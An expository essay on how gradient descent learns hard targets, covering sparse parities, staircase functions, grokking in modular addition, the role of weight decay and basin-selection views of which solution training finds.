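*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a hard target need not produce a landscape full of bad local minima. The paper studies tree tensor networks, which combine inputs through a tree of small maps, each linear in every one of its inputs separately. These networks can compute any parity exactly, but gradient descent can't learn parities efficiently in them. Yet for every target such a network can represent, a local minimum is also a global one, provided that no smaller weights would produce the same output. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves this condition if it holds at the start.

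Furman and colleagues' parity example contains an extremely flat saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some path still leads down. Near the saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times the distance from it raised to the power *d*/2 + 1, where *d* is the number of bits. With 32 bits the power is 17, so moving 0.1 away lowers the loss by at most 10⁻¹⁷ times that constant. The result covers one saddle of one target, and they don't show that training has to pass near it. But it shows that a landscape without traps can still give gradient descent almost no slope to follow.

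### Special starts and small batches

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD can overcome this obstacle. With a batch size of 1, it can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network and its starting weights must be specially built so that the training steps in effect carry out that efficient algorithm, but their construction doesn't depend on which target is the true one. The result still holds with a limited amount of noise in the gradients.

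This doesn't contradict the variance bound, which concerns the average gradient. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's input and label, so a suitably constructed network can use it to record both. Averaging over a large batch loses this information about individual examples.

Abbe and Sandon also prove a limit for noisy gradients averaged over batches of *m* examples:

error ≥ ½ − (*J*/*σ*) × (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4).

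*σ* is the size of the noise added to the gradients, and *J* is the total length of the scaled average gradients when the same network trains on random labels. *C* is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets, which is 2⁻ᵈ for parities. As the batch size *m* and the number of bits *d* grow, the bound approaches ½, the error of guessing. At *m* = 1 it usually places no limit on the error. The fourth root makes the bound weak for ordinary batches too. If *J*/*σ* is 100, the bound guarantees only an error of at least about 40%, even with batches of a trillion examples. The experiments are therefore better evidence than this theorem that standard training fails.

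What SGD can learn depends on the combination of batch size and numerical precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that, with fine enough precision, SGD at any batch size can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. But if the batch size times the squared rounding error grows faster than log *d*, SGD can do no more than a statistical query method, which learns only from approximate averages over the data and cannot learn parities efficiently. Rounding this coarse erases the differences between batches of size *b*, which are about 1/√*b*.

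Nobody trains networks from these special starts in practice. An ordinary random start treats all input bits alike, so if training fails on a randomly chosen parity, it will also fail on a typical fixed one. The negative results therefore apply to ordinary starts with limited precision or large batches, but they don't cover every possible use of gradients.

### When only a few bits matter

The variance bound averages over all parities, and nearly all of them depend on many bits. With 30 input bits, only about 4 in a million depend on three or fewer. These sparse parities are much easier. With 50 input bits, there are only 19,600 parities that depend on exactly three, so the bound for that collection allows a typical signal of *G*/140.

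Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that a usable signal of this kind exists. Their simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, trained with the correlation loss. The neuron is active when at least as many inputs are 1 as −1, so its slope depends on a majority vote of the bits. The average gradient for weight *i* is, apart from its sign,

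average of (label × *xᵢ* × [1 if the neuron is active, 0 otherwise]).

Multiplying the label by *xᵢ* removes bit *i* from the product if that bit is relevant, because *xᵢ*² = 1, and adds it otherwise. For a parity of *k* bits, the gradient therefore measures how well a majority vote correlates with a parity of *k* − 1 bits for a relevant weight, and of *k* + 1 bits for an irrelevant one. A majority vote correlates better with smaller parities, so relevant weights get larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

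For a parity of 4 bits out of 51, the gradient has size 0.00115 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. A single example adds noise of about 0.7 to each entry, so it takes roughly 400,000 examples just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. In general, for a parity of *k* bits out of *d*, the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights is of order *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Finding the relevant bits takes about *d*^(*k*−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same power of *d* as for a hidden direction with information exponent *k*.

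This neuron also shows how the two meanings of sensing differ. A single ReLU neuron can't compute a parity, so its gradient has no solution to point toward, but the gradient still identifies the target.

Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can use this signal to learn a sparse parity with SGD. The theorem requires starting weights of 1 and −1 and batches of at least about *dᵏ* examples, large enough for the relevant bits to stand out after one step. It also requires an even *k*, because the correlation between a majority vote and a parity of an even number of bits is zero. For odd *k*, the neurons need a bias to break the symmetry.

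Their experiments worked under much looser conditions. They covered 15 kinds of network, from a single neuron with a wavy activation function to layers of 1,000 neurons, on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024, with three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights. In every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy on a test batch within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also learned these parities, but they needed the Adam optimiser and batches of at least 16.

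The number of steps grew roughly as a power of *d*, with a larger exponent for larger *k*. The exponent also increased on longer inputs, so results from the small experiments can't be safely extrapolated. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights drift while SGD is still estimating the gradient, which changes the gradient.

### A flat loss can hide steady growth

In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The runs don't fit a random search for the right subset. In a random search among 19,600 subsets, about 50 runs in a million would succeed on their first guess, but Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no early successes. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even with different batches. A random search should finish much sooner with a thousand times as many neurons, but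 widening the network didn't speed up training in proportion.

Networks also learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 when 49% of their training labels had been flipped at random. Ordinary Gaussian elimination fails with even a few wrong labels, so the networks were not running that algorithm.

Barak and colleagues use a simplified network to show how progress can be steady while accuracy stays flat. The network divides the input into *k* blocks, computes one weighted sum per block and multiplies the sums together. The hidden parity uses one bit from each block. With the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Gradient descent moves each relevant weight in proportion to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks, so the relevant weights reinforce one another.

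In an example with three blocks of 10,000 bits, every weight starts at 1. The three relevant weights share a common value *u*, which grows at a rate of *u*². This gives *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), so the whole process takes about one unit of time. Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but each block still has 9,999 irrelevant weights, and accuracy is about 50.0002%. Accuracy passes 51% only after 97% of the time, when *u* is about 35, and then rises rapidly to 100%. Barak and colleagues prove that, when *k* is at least 3, the plateau takes up a growing share of the run as the blocks get longer, much as the search phase does for a hidden direction.

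### Intermediate steps bring back the signal

A task with a faint signal can become easy if training also gives feedback on intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small images, each containing a line that sloped either up or down. The network received *k* images and had to output the parity of their slopes. In the end-to-end version, it was trained only on the final answer, while in the decomposed version it was also trained on the correct slope for each image.

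The decomposed version quickly learned the task for every *k* tested, using 2,500 training steps. The end-to-end version worked for one or two images but failed completely from three onwards, even with 20,000 steps. Both versions had the same architecture and the same final goal.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a matching bound for an idealised task in which the inputs are normally distributed and a linear rule decides each slope. The variance of the gradient across possible rules is at most *G*² times (*c*√(*k* log *d*/*d*))^*k*, where *c* is a constant. For images of 784 pixels, and ignoring *c*, the factor multiplying *G*² falls from about 0.09 for one image to 0.001 for four, which is a large drop but hardly an exponential barrier. Their direct measurement is more convincing. At the starting weights, they compared the average signal for the slope-detecting part of the network with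 its variation between examples. With end-to-end training, this ratio was extremely small for three or more images, and training also began to fail at three.

End-to-end training can work where training one layer at a time fails. Barak and colleagues built networks whose neurons square their inputs. A single layer of these neurons can't represent a parity of 4 bits, and training the first layer on its own gives an average gradient of exactly zero. Two layers can compute the 4-bit parity as the parity of two smaller parities. Training them together worked in all 10 runs, because the second layer's weights gave the first layer the gradient signal it lacked on its own.

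### Staircase functions

Sometimes the target itself provides the intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three relevant bits among *d*, each bit being 1 or −1:

*h*₁ = *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ and *h*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃.

One target function is an ordinary sparse parity, which is a product of a few inputs. Another, called a staircase, adds two simpler terms that build up to the same product. Any method with fixed features, which adjusts only the output layer, needs at least about *d*³ examples to learn either function. A wide two-layer network trained with one-pass SGD can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to *d*, but that number isn't enough for the parity.

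We can follow the mechanism in a single neuron. Early in training, while the network's output is still small, the average push on the weight of bit *i* is the average of target × *zᵢ* × the neuron's slope. Suppose that the slope is (1 + *s*)², where *s* is the neuron's weighted sum, and that all the weights start at zero. For the staircase, the pushes are then:

- 1 on the weight of *z*₁, from the first term.
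- 2*w*₁ on the weight of *z*₂, which is zero until the neuron has begun to use *z*₁.
- 2*w*₁*w*₂ on the weight of *z*₃, which is zero until the neuron uses both of the others.

Each new weight creates the signal for the next. For the lone product, the push on *w*₁ is 2*w*₂*w*₃, and the pushes on the other two weights have the same form. If all three weights start at zero, they stay at zero. With random starting weights of about 1/√*d*, or 0.1 for 100 bits, the push is only about 0.02.

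Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz prove that learning with a number of examples proportional to *d* is possible only if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This condition is almost sufficient, with rare exceptions caused by symmetry. For example, the function *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₃ + *z*₂*z*₄ meets the condition, but swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves the function unchanged. In their setting, the network can't break this symmetry, so it never learns to match *z*₃ with *z*₁ and *z*₄ with *z*₂.

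Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) later allowed terms that add several new bits at once. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, they define the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits that must be found at once when the terms are taken in the most favourable order. They conjecture that SGD needs about *d*^(*L*−1) steps for a leap of *L*, or about *d* if that is larger. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on certain functions of normally distributed inputs.

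The rule implies that a small addition to the target can greatly reduce the number of training steps. With 100 input bits, the product of 8 bits has a leap of 8 and takes about 10¹⁴ steps to learn. Adding the product of the first 4 of those bits to the target reduces the leap to 4 and the number of steps to about a million.

In a simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs. The target was the sum of *z*₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error plateaued before each new product, then dropped. The first term took about *d* steps, the next two about *d*³ each and the last about *d*⁴, which matches leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. On each plateau, the network had already learned everything that the current gradient made easy, and was slowly picking out the next group of bits.

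Work on reasoning in language models uses the same idea by putting the intermediate steps in the training text. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a chain of 3-bit parities. Revealing one of the bits leaves a 2-bit parity, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the sequence. By the *d*^(*k*−1) rule, the original would need about the square of that number. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trains transformers on traces that record the parity of the first relevant bit, then the first two, and so on. Researchers still believe that parities are hard for gradient-based training without such traces.

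### What a plateau in the loss can mean

A loss curve can therefore be flat for two reasons. The gradient may contain no usable signal, as with a random parity of 30 bits, or training may be accumulating a faint signal that hasn't affected the loss yet, as with a sparse parity. Waiting makes sense only in the second case. The loss looks the same in both, so we need other measurements to tell them apart.

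Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. A consistent push eventually moves a weight further than noise alone would, as in a random walk with drift. Because weights also move when a network is learning nothing, this measure has to be compared with its value when the same network is trained on noise. In their sparse parity runs, it rose clearly above that baseline while the loss and accuracy were still flat.

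Early in a plateau, this measure can't separate the two cases, because the accumulated noise is still larger than the accumulated signal. A more sensitive test is to stop the run and use extra data to measure the gradient at the current weights. We compute a batch's gradient with the true labels and again with the labels shuffled. Subtracting the second gradient from the first removes most of the part unrelated to the target. If we repeat this on an independent batch, the noise in the two differences is unrelated, so a consistently positive inner product between them indicates a real signal. A result near zero only sets an upper limit on the signal, and a larger batch might still reveal one.

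When runs eventually succeed, the timing of the drop in loss provides another test. We can save the weights late in the plateau and resume training from them several times with different batches. If training has been accumulating a signal, the resumed runs should all reach the drop in roughly the time the original run had left. If it has been searching at random, with no memory of earlier attempts, they should take as long on average as runs from the beginning.

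Neither kind of test shows how long the plateau will last, but trying a smaller version of the task can help estimate it. If shortening the input reduces the plateau in line with a low power of *d*, the full-sized task may be feasible, although such forecasts are optimistic because the exponent rose in Barak and colleagues' larger experiments. If each extra bit roughly doubles the time, more training is unlikely to help, and intermediate targets are a better use of effort.

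Whether a target produces a long plateau also depends on the network. When Barak and colleagues used large batches to train a network of 1,000 neurons that raise their input to the power *k*, the error on sparse parities began to fall almost immediately and kept falling steadily. ReLU networks of the same width had a plateau at every batch size, and nobody has explained the difference.

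## Does a network start building the general solution while it is memorising?

When a network learns a sparse parity, its weights grow in useful ways long before its accuracy changes. Grokking is harder to explain, because the network begins to generalise long after it gets every training example right, when the errors that drove its progress have nearly vanished.

The standard example is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 as the fixed number, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of these and tested it on the rest. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch. The optimiser was AdamW with strong weight decay, which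 pulls all the weights toward zero. The network soon fitted the training sums but took about 10,000 epochs to get the others right.

### The algorithm in the finished network

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, and the first layer stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The middle layers combine these values for *a* and *b* with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. For each possible answer *c*, the last layer then computes

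cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The calculation needs no separate step for the remainder, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through *k* full circles.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the sum of the two scores rules it out. The main network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

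Two interventions support this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions in the last hidden layer that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it falls as the weights that implement the algorithm (its circuit) begin to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It is low when the network can fit those examples by memorisation alone, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

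| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation, and fell faster during cleanup, when the network lost most of what it had memorised. Performance on the test set therefore improved suddenly about 8,000 epochs after the circuit began to form.

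The measures in these curves improved steadily over thousands of epochs, which rules out the popular explanation that the network wanders among equally good memorising solutions until it happens to hit the general one. Every step also used all the training data, so there was no batch noise to make the weights wander.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on other group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, where combining two means doing one after the other. The networks represented each element as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Adding angles is a special case, because multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. Two kinds of network used versions of the method on all seven groups tested.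 On the five-object task, restricted and excluded loss showed the same three phases, though the phases partly overlapped.

In the main run on that task, two parts of the general solution appeared at very different times. By about epoch 250, the network could track whether a rearrangement was even or odd, which only narrows the answer from 120 possibilities to 60. The part that tracks where the objects go took about 200 times as long, appearing around epoch 50,000. The finished network depended almost entirely on this later part. Removing it raised the loss to 7.23, while removing the even-odd part raised the loss only to 0.0006.

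### What the curves show about the first gradient

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* cites Nanda and colleagues' work as evidence that the first gradient already points slightly toward the general algorithm. The published curves don't show this. Excluded loss fell along with training loss for the first 1,400 epochs, and Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused during that phase. By these measures, the circuit for the general algorithm first became visible about 1,400 epochs into the 14,000-epoch run, just after the network had finished memorising. Memorisation also took about 1,400 epochs in four further runs.

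Other signals may come earlier. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that slow oscillations in the training loss during the first epochs can predict whether a network will grok later. But we can't infer which way a network's gradient points just from knowing whether it will generalise.

The circuit could still have been growing before it became visible. Suppose that it has two parts with strengths *a* and *b*, and that only their product affects the output. The loss is

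*L* = ½(1 − *ab*)².

With infinitesimal steps, *a* grows at a rate of *b*(1 − *ab*) and *b* at a rate of *a*(1 − *ab*), so each part helps the other grow. If both start at 0.01, they grow tenfold to about 0.1 by time 2.3, but their product is still only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by about 2%. By time 5, the loss has fallen by 90%. In this model the essay would be right, since the first gradient points straight at the solution (1, 1), with an alignment cosine of 1.

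The circuit for modular addition also needs several layers to work together, so its early growth could be equally hard to see in the outputs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a random network contains faint versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. They found some support in a task where a network continues a repeated sequence of random symbols. The usual solution needs one component that looks up the previous symbol and another that uses the result. Neither component is useful alone, yet the network learned the task, with a sudden drop in loss, even when every example was new and there was nothing to memorise.

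### Gradual growth is weak evidence about the start

Even if the circuit visibly grew from the first epoch, that wouldn't show that the first gradient pointed toward it. Researchers identify the key frequencies by looking at the finished network. If all 56 frequencies drifted at random and the network ended up relying on the five strongest, a plot of those five would still tend to rise. The alignment cosine has the same bias when it is measured toward a run's own final weights.

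The network can also learn solutions that use frequencies other than these five. In Nanda and colleagues' other four runs, it settled on three or four frequencies, and the choice differed from run to run. No frequency has an advantage in general, because the task is symmetric. If we multiply every number by 2 and keep only the remainders, all the correct sums remain correct, but each frequency turns into a different one. Neither the random starting weights nor the random choice of training sums favours any number, so before we draw them, every frequency is equally likely to become a key frequency.

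There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. Only chance features of the starting weights and the training set can make the first gradient favour the five that the network ends up using. The gradient might instead strengthen all 56 slightly, which would point it toward general solutions as a group but not specifically toward the one that training reaches.

### Memorising removes the errors that drive the circuit

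The memorising and general algorithms aren't independent, because they correct the same training errors. Once memorising has removed those errors, the general circuit has almost nothing left to correct. The essay instead suggests picturing the sum of two independent basins, one for each algorithm, so that gradient descent could move down both at once.

We can add this to the toy model. Suppose there are three training examples, and the correct output is always 1. Each example has its own memorising weight *mᵢ*, while all three share the circuit *ab*. The loss is

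*L* = ½(1 − *m*₁ − *ab*)² + ½(1 − *m*₂ − *ab*)² + ½(1 − *m*₃ − *ab*)².

The network's output on a new example is *ab*, because it has no memorised answer for that example. If the memorising weights start at 0 and *a* and *b* start at 0.01, gradient descent fits the three training examples within about 5 units of time. By then *a* and *b* have grown 18-fold, to 0.18, so the network has started to build the general circuit while memorising. But its output on a new example is only 0.03, and it stays there because the training errors have gone.

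More data changes the result. With ten examples, the errors on all ten contribute to each update of *a* and *b*, and the circuit supplies 57% of the correct output by the time the network has fitted the data. Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in their transformers. Networks trained on 60% or more of the possible sums generalised immediately, while those trained on 30% to 50% grokked. Those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. So the early gradients may lead the network to the general solution when data are plentiful, but leave it well short when data are scarce.

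If weight decay shrinks every weight in the three-example model by 0.1% per unit of time, the circuit starts to grow again, and the output on a new example reaches one half after about 2,350 units. This delay is several hundred times longer than the time it took to fit the training data. The output eventually levels off at two thirds, because with so few examples some memorising is still useful.

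Weight decay raises *a* and *b* indirectly. It shrinks all the weights, including these two, but shrinking the memorising weights leaves small errors on the training examples. The gradient of the loss then strengthens both the memorising weights and the circuit. Each memorising weight corrects one example, while the circuit corrects all three, so the circuit gets a larger push relative to its size and gradually replaces the memorising weights.

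### The weight-decay account

According to this rival account, the data lead the network to a memorising solution, and weight decay moves it from there to the general one. *Omnigrok* (2023) gives an early version, in which a network that starts with large weights moves quickly to a nearby solution that fits only the training data. Without regularisation (a pressure toward simpler solutions, such as weight decay), it stays there because the gradient of the training loss is almost zero.

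*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) illustrates the account with a model that learns to add from one example, 1 + 1 = 2. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, so any weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), the model reached a very low training loss near (0, 2) in about 10 steps. Weight decay then moved it along the line of perfect fits to (1, 1), the point on that line closest to zero, and the test loss took a few hundred steps to fall.

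The example also shows that a high alignment cosine does not guarantee that training will reach the general solution. At (−1, 1) the negative gradient points along (1, 1), while the general solution lies in the direction (2, 0). The cosine is 0.71, far higher than any value researchers have measured in real networks. If training followed the data gradient alone, every step would point partly toward the general solution, but training would stop at (0, 2), where the remaining displacement is perpendicular to the direction of those steps.

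Muşat proves a general version of this. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the cosine between the loss gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. The gradient therefore keeps the weights close to the set but hardly moves them along it. Weight decay moves them along it, approximately in the direction that reduces their overall size fastest while keeping the training loss at zero.

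Muşat simulated training without a memorisation phase. A two-layer network learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the pairs. At every step, the output layer was the smallest set of weights that fitted the training data exactly, so the training loss was always zero. The first layer's weights moved in the direction that the theory predicts. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect by about 2,000. The general solution can therefore emerge after a plateau even if no gradient from a memorisation phase has started to build it.

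Both the data and weight decay determine the direction in which the network moves in this simulation. The quantity that falls is the squared size of the first layer plus the squared size of the output weights needed to fit the labels. The data determine which weights fit and how large they must be, and weight decay moves the network toward smaller weights that fit. The first layer changes so that smaller output weights can produce the correct answers.

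The theorem assumes squared loss, infinitesimal steps and weight decay close to zero. Nanda and colleagues used cross-entropy, which always leaves some slope, and weight decay that shrank each weight by 0.1% per step. If nothing opposed it, that decay would reduce a weight to a quarter of its size over the 1,400 epochs of memorisation. In their runs, fitting the data and shrinking the weights were never cleanly separate stages.

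### What happens without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues also trained the transformer with no weight decay. It never generalised, and excluded loss never rose. A weight decay of 3 brought grokking forward to about 3,000 epochs, while 0.3 delayed it to about 20,000. (One sentence in the paper attaches these two times to the wrong settings, but its figure caption and its general conclusion have the order right.)

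This is good evidence that the training loss alone was not enough in that set-up, but the early gradients may still have contributed something. In the three-example toy model without weight decay, the circuit grows 18-fold and then stops at 3% of the correct output. A contribution that small would barely change excluded loss, so the real network might have made a similar start.

Networks can also grok with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, in place of weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues made this change, the networks grokked in all three runs at each of two dropout rates. Dropout disturbs memorised answers, so it may keep producing errors that the general circuit can correct. An ℓ₁ penalty, which also shrinks weights but favours making many of them exactly zero, never produced grokking. A general preference for small weights is therefore neither necessary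 nor sufficient for grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both encourage the network to spread a computation over many neurons, as the angle algorithm requires.

### Uneven gradients

A different explanation is that the data gradient leads to the general solution, but very slowly. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, demonstrate this with a linear classifier that has two input features. The first determines the label and has a variance of 1. The second is irrelevant and has a tiny variance, *ε*, so a wrong weight on it hardly affects the loss. Each step of size *η* removes a fraction *ηε* of that weight. With *η* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.001, halving the weight takes about 6,900 steps.

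The classifier soon gets the training examples right because they all lie well away from the boundary between the classes. The test examples lie where a slightly tilted boundary gives the wrong answer, so the classifier gets them wrong for much longer. If the irrelevant weight starts large, the delay is proportional to 1/*ε*. Even without weight decay, the training loss still slopes gently toward the general solution after training accuracy reaches 100%, whereas in Muşat's examples there is no such slope once the model fits the data.

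Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's remedy is to give all the independent patterns in a layer's gradient the same strength, much as Muon does with its running average. With this method, a two-layer network learning modular addition from half of the possible sums generalised within a few epochs, while ordinary SGD went through a long plateau. The method also nearly eliminated the plateau on modular multiplication and sparse parities.

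This result is hard to explain by weight decay alone. The weight decay was 0.0001 and the step size was 0.7. With 97 as the fixed number, an epoch took about 10 steps, so ten epochs of ordinary decay would shrink the weights by only 0.7%. That seems far too little to turn a memorising solution into a general one. The rescaling may have amplified the decay as well, and a run with no decay would settle this. If the method still worked, it would mean that the gradients contained enough information from the start to find the general solution, but in patterns too weak for ordinary SGD to use quickly.

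But equalising the patterns changes the first step and therefore every later gradient. The experiment shows what training can do with rescaled gradients, but not whether the gradients on the ordinary training path also pointed toward the general solution.

### Low-dimensional paths

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) examines the shape of the path that a network's weights take during training. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six arithmetic operations, and the models grokked four of them. In the attention layers, one principal component captured 68% to 83% of the variation in the weights over a run. This might suggest that the network moved steadily toward one destination.

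Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a random walk in many dimensions puts about 61% of its variance in the first principal component. Xu found that the grokking runs exceeded his random-walk baseline by 5 to 20 standard deviations, so some real drift is likely. But weight decay also produces drift. In the addition runs, which took about 2,900 steps to grok, decay alone would shrink the starting weights by about 95%, moving them in a straight line toward zero. Much of the path's low dimensionality may therefore come from this shrinkage, which has nothing to do with the general solution.

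Another of Xu's comparisons supports the same conclusion. He measured how strongly one direction dominated ten successive updates at a time, using the ratio between neighbouring singular values. The ratio averaged 2.83 in runs without weight decay, which only memorised, and 1.40 before grokking in runs with it. Over short stretches, then, updates were more concentrated in one direction in the runs that only memorised than in those that later generalised.

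Xu also found that swapping the order of two batches can give an early warning of grokking. He took a step on one batch and then another, repeated this in the opposite order, and compared the results. The difference grows when the loss surface is strongly curved. It began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and with the smallest step size it did so in the first 5% of the run. But it also rose for the two operations that never grokked, though ultimately by much less. When Xu pushed the weights along the directions of this difference, the network didn't grok any sooner, so the curvature seems to be a symptom of grokking rather than its cause.

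### Testing the direction of the gradient

Xu's projection of the gradient is the closest published experiment to a direct test. He took 16 directions from the recorded path of the attention weights and, from step 500 on, kept the part of the gradient along them while reducing the rest. Cutting the rest by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Doing the same with 16 random directions made almost no difference unless the rest was removed completely. Xu concludes that grokking depends on movement along the specific directions of the learned path.

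The experiment supports nearly the opposite conclusion. It kept the movement along those directions and removed the movement perpendicular to them, so the perpendicular movement must have been important. The random control is also weaker than it looks. Sixteen random directions contain only about 0.006% of a random gradient's squared length, so reducing everything else is nearly the same as shrinking the whole gradient, and AdamW cancels almost all of that change by dividing by the gradient's recent size. Removing everything else completely is uninformative because it leaves the embeddings and most of the other weights with no gradient.

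The intervention also began after memorisation, so it isn't evidence about the first gradient. To test the essay's claim, we could compute the gradient at the starting weights and measure how much a small step along it would strengthen each of the 56 frequencies in the outputs. We would then train the network normally and see which frequencies it ends up using. The unused frequencies are a natural baseline, because the task's symmetry gives no frequency an advantage before the random draws. If the frequencies the network ends up using regularly rank near the top over many runs, the first gradient contains information about the circuit that training will build.

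A second control would be to shuffle the labels in the training set. If the same frequencies still get the largest push, the starting weights favoured them and the rule of addition played no part. If the total push across all 56 frequencies is larger with the true labels than with shuffled ones, the gradient leans toward general solutions, even if it doesn't single out the one the network eventually learns.

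The projection needs to be measured before the network has fitted its data. In the three-example toy model, the loss gradient keeps pushing the circuit's weights up throughout the long plateau, but only because weight decay keeps reintroducing the errors. A positive projection measured at epoch 5,000 would therefore be consistent with both accounts.

Changing when weight decay acts would separate them further. We could train without it until the network has memorised the data, record the strength of every frequency, and then switch it on. If the strongest frequencies at that point usually become the key ones, and their lead has grown since the start of training, then the data gradient began forming the circuit during memorisation and weight decay finished it. If their lead has not grown, memorisation did not help determine which frequencies became key.

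## What does this imply about which solution training finds?

A network can often fit its training data with any of several algorithms that give different outputs on new inputs. In one common picture, each algorithm has its own basin in the loss landscape, and training is more likely to end in a larger basin. In the rival picture, the network builds parts of several algorithms at once, and another may later replace the one that now produces most of its output. If the rival picture is right, a network's present behaviour is a poor guide to how it will behave after more training.

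### Basins of different sizes

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) makes the basin picture precise. Around a solution, there is a region of weight settings with loss within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like *ε*^*λ*, where the exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. For example, the bowl *x*² + *y*² has *λ* = 1, so making *ε* 100 times smaller makes the region 100 times smaller. If the loss is just *x*², so that *y* doesn't matter, *λ* is ½ and the region becomes only 10 times smaller.

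In Bayesian statistics, which gives every weight setting a probability based on how well it fits the data, a basin's share of the probability depends on

*n* × (training loss) + *λ* log *n*,

where *n* is the number of examples and lower values are better. Between two basins with equal training loss, the one with the smaller *λ* eventually wins. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 2 in *λ* makes one basin about a million times more probable than the other, ignoring constants.

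Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random seeds and estimated *λ* from the training data alone. After the networks memorised the data, *λ* rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved. They interpret grokking as a move from a complex basin that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

Their formulas don't give that order. With 1,024 hidden neurons, *λ* is at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for a typical general solution. The first figure is for a network whose first layer is frozen, so the two aren't comparable, and a general solution with fewer distinct neurons would have a lower value. The evidence for the order is therefore the measured curve. The theory also covers only which basin is more probable, and Cullen and colleagues leave the question of when SGD moves between basins to experiment.

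### Can a network be in two basins at once?

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues that the basin picture makes the wrong prediction about grokking, because the general circuit grows while the network still relies on memorisation. According to the essay, the visible basin reflects whichever algorithm currently affects the loss most, so a better algorithm may be improving without showing up in it.

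Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, suggests why training might favor the better algorithm. Training on each example the algorithm handles strengthens it, as with the shared circuit in the three-example model of grokking, while training on other examples tends to degrade a circuit that handles only one. Rohin Shah points out in a comment on the post that this advantage lasts only while there are errors left to correct.

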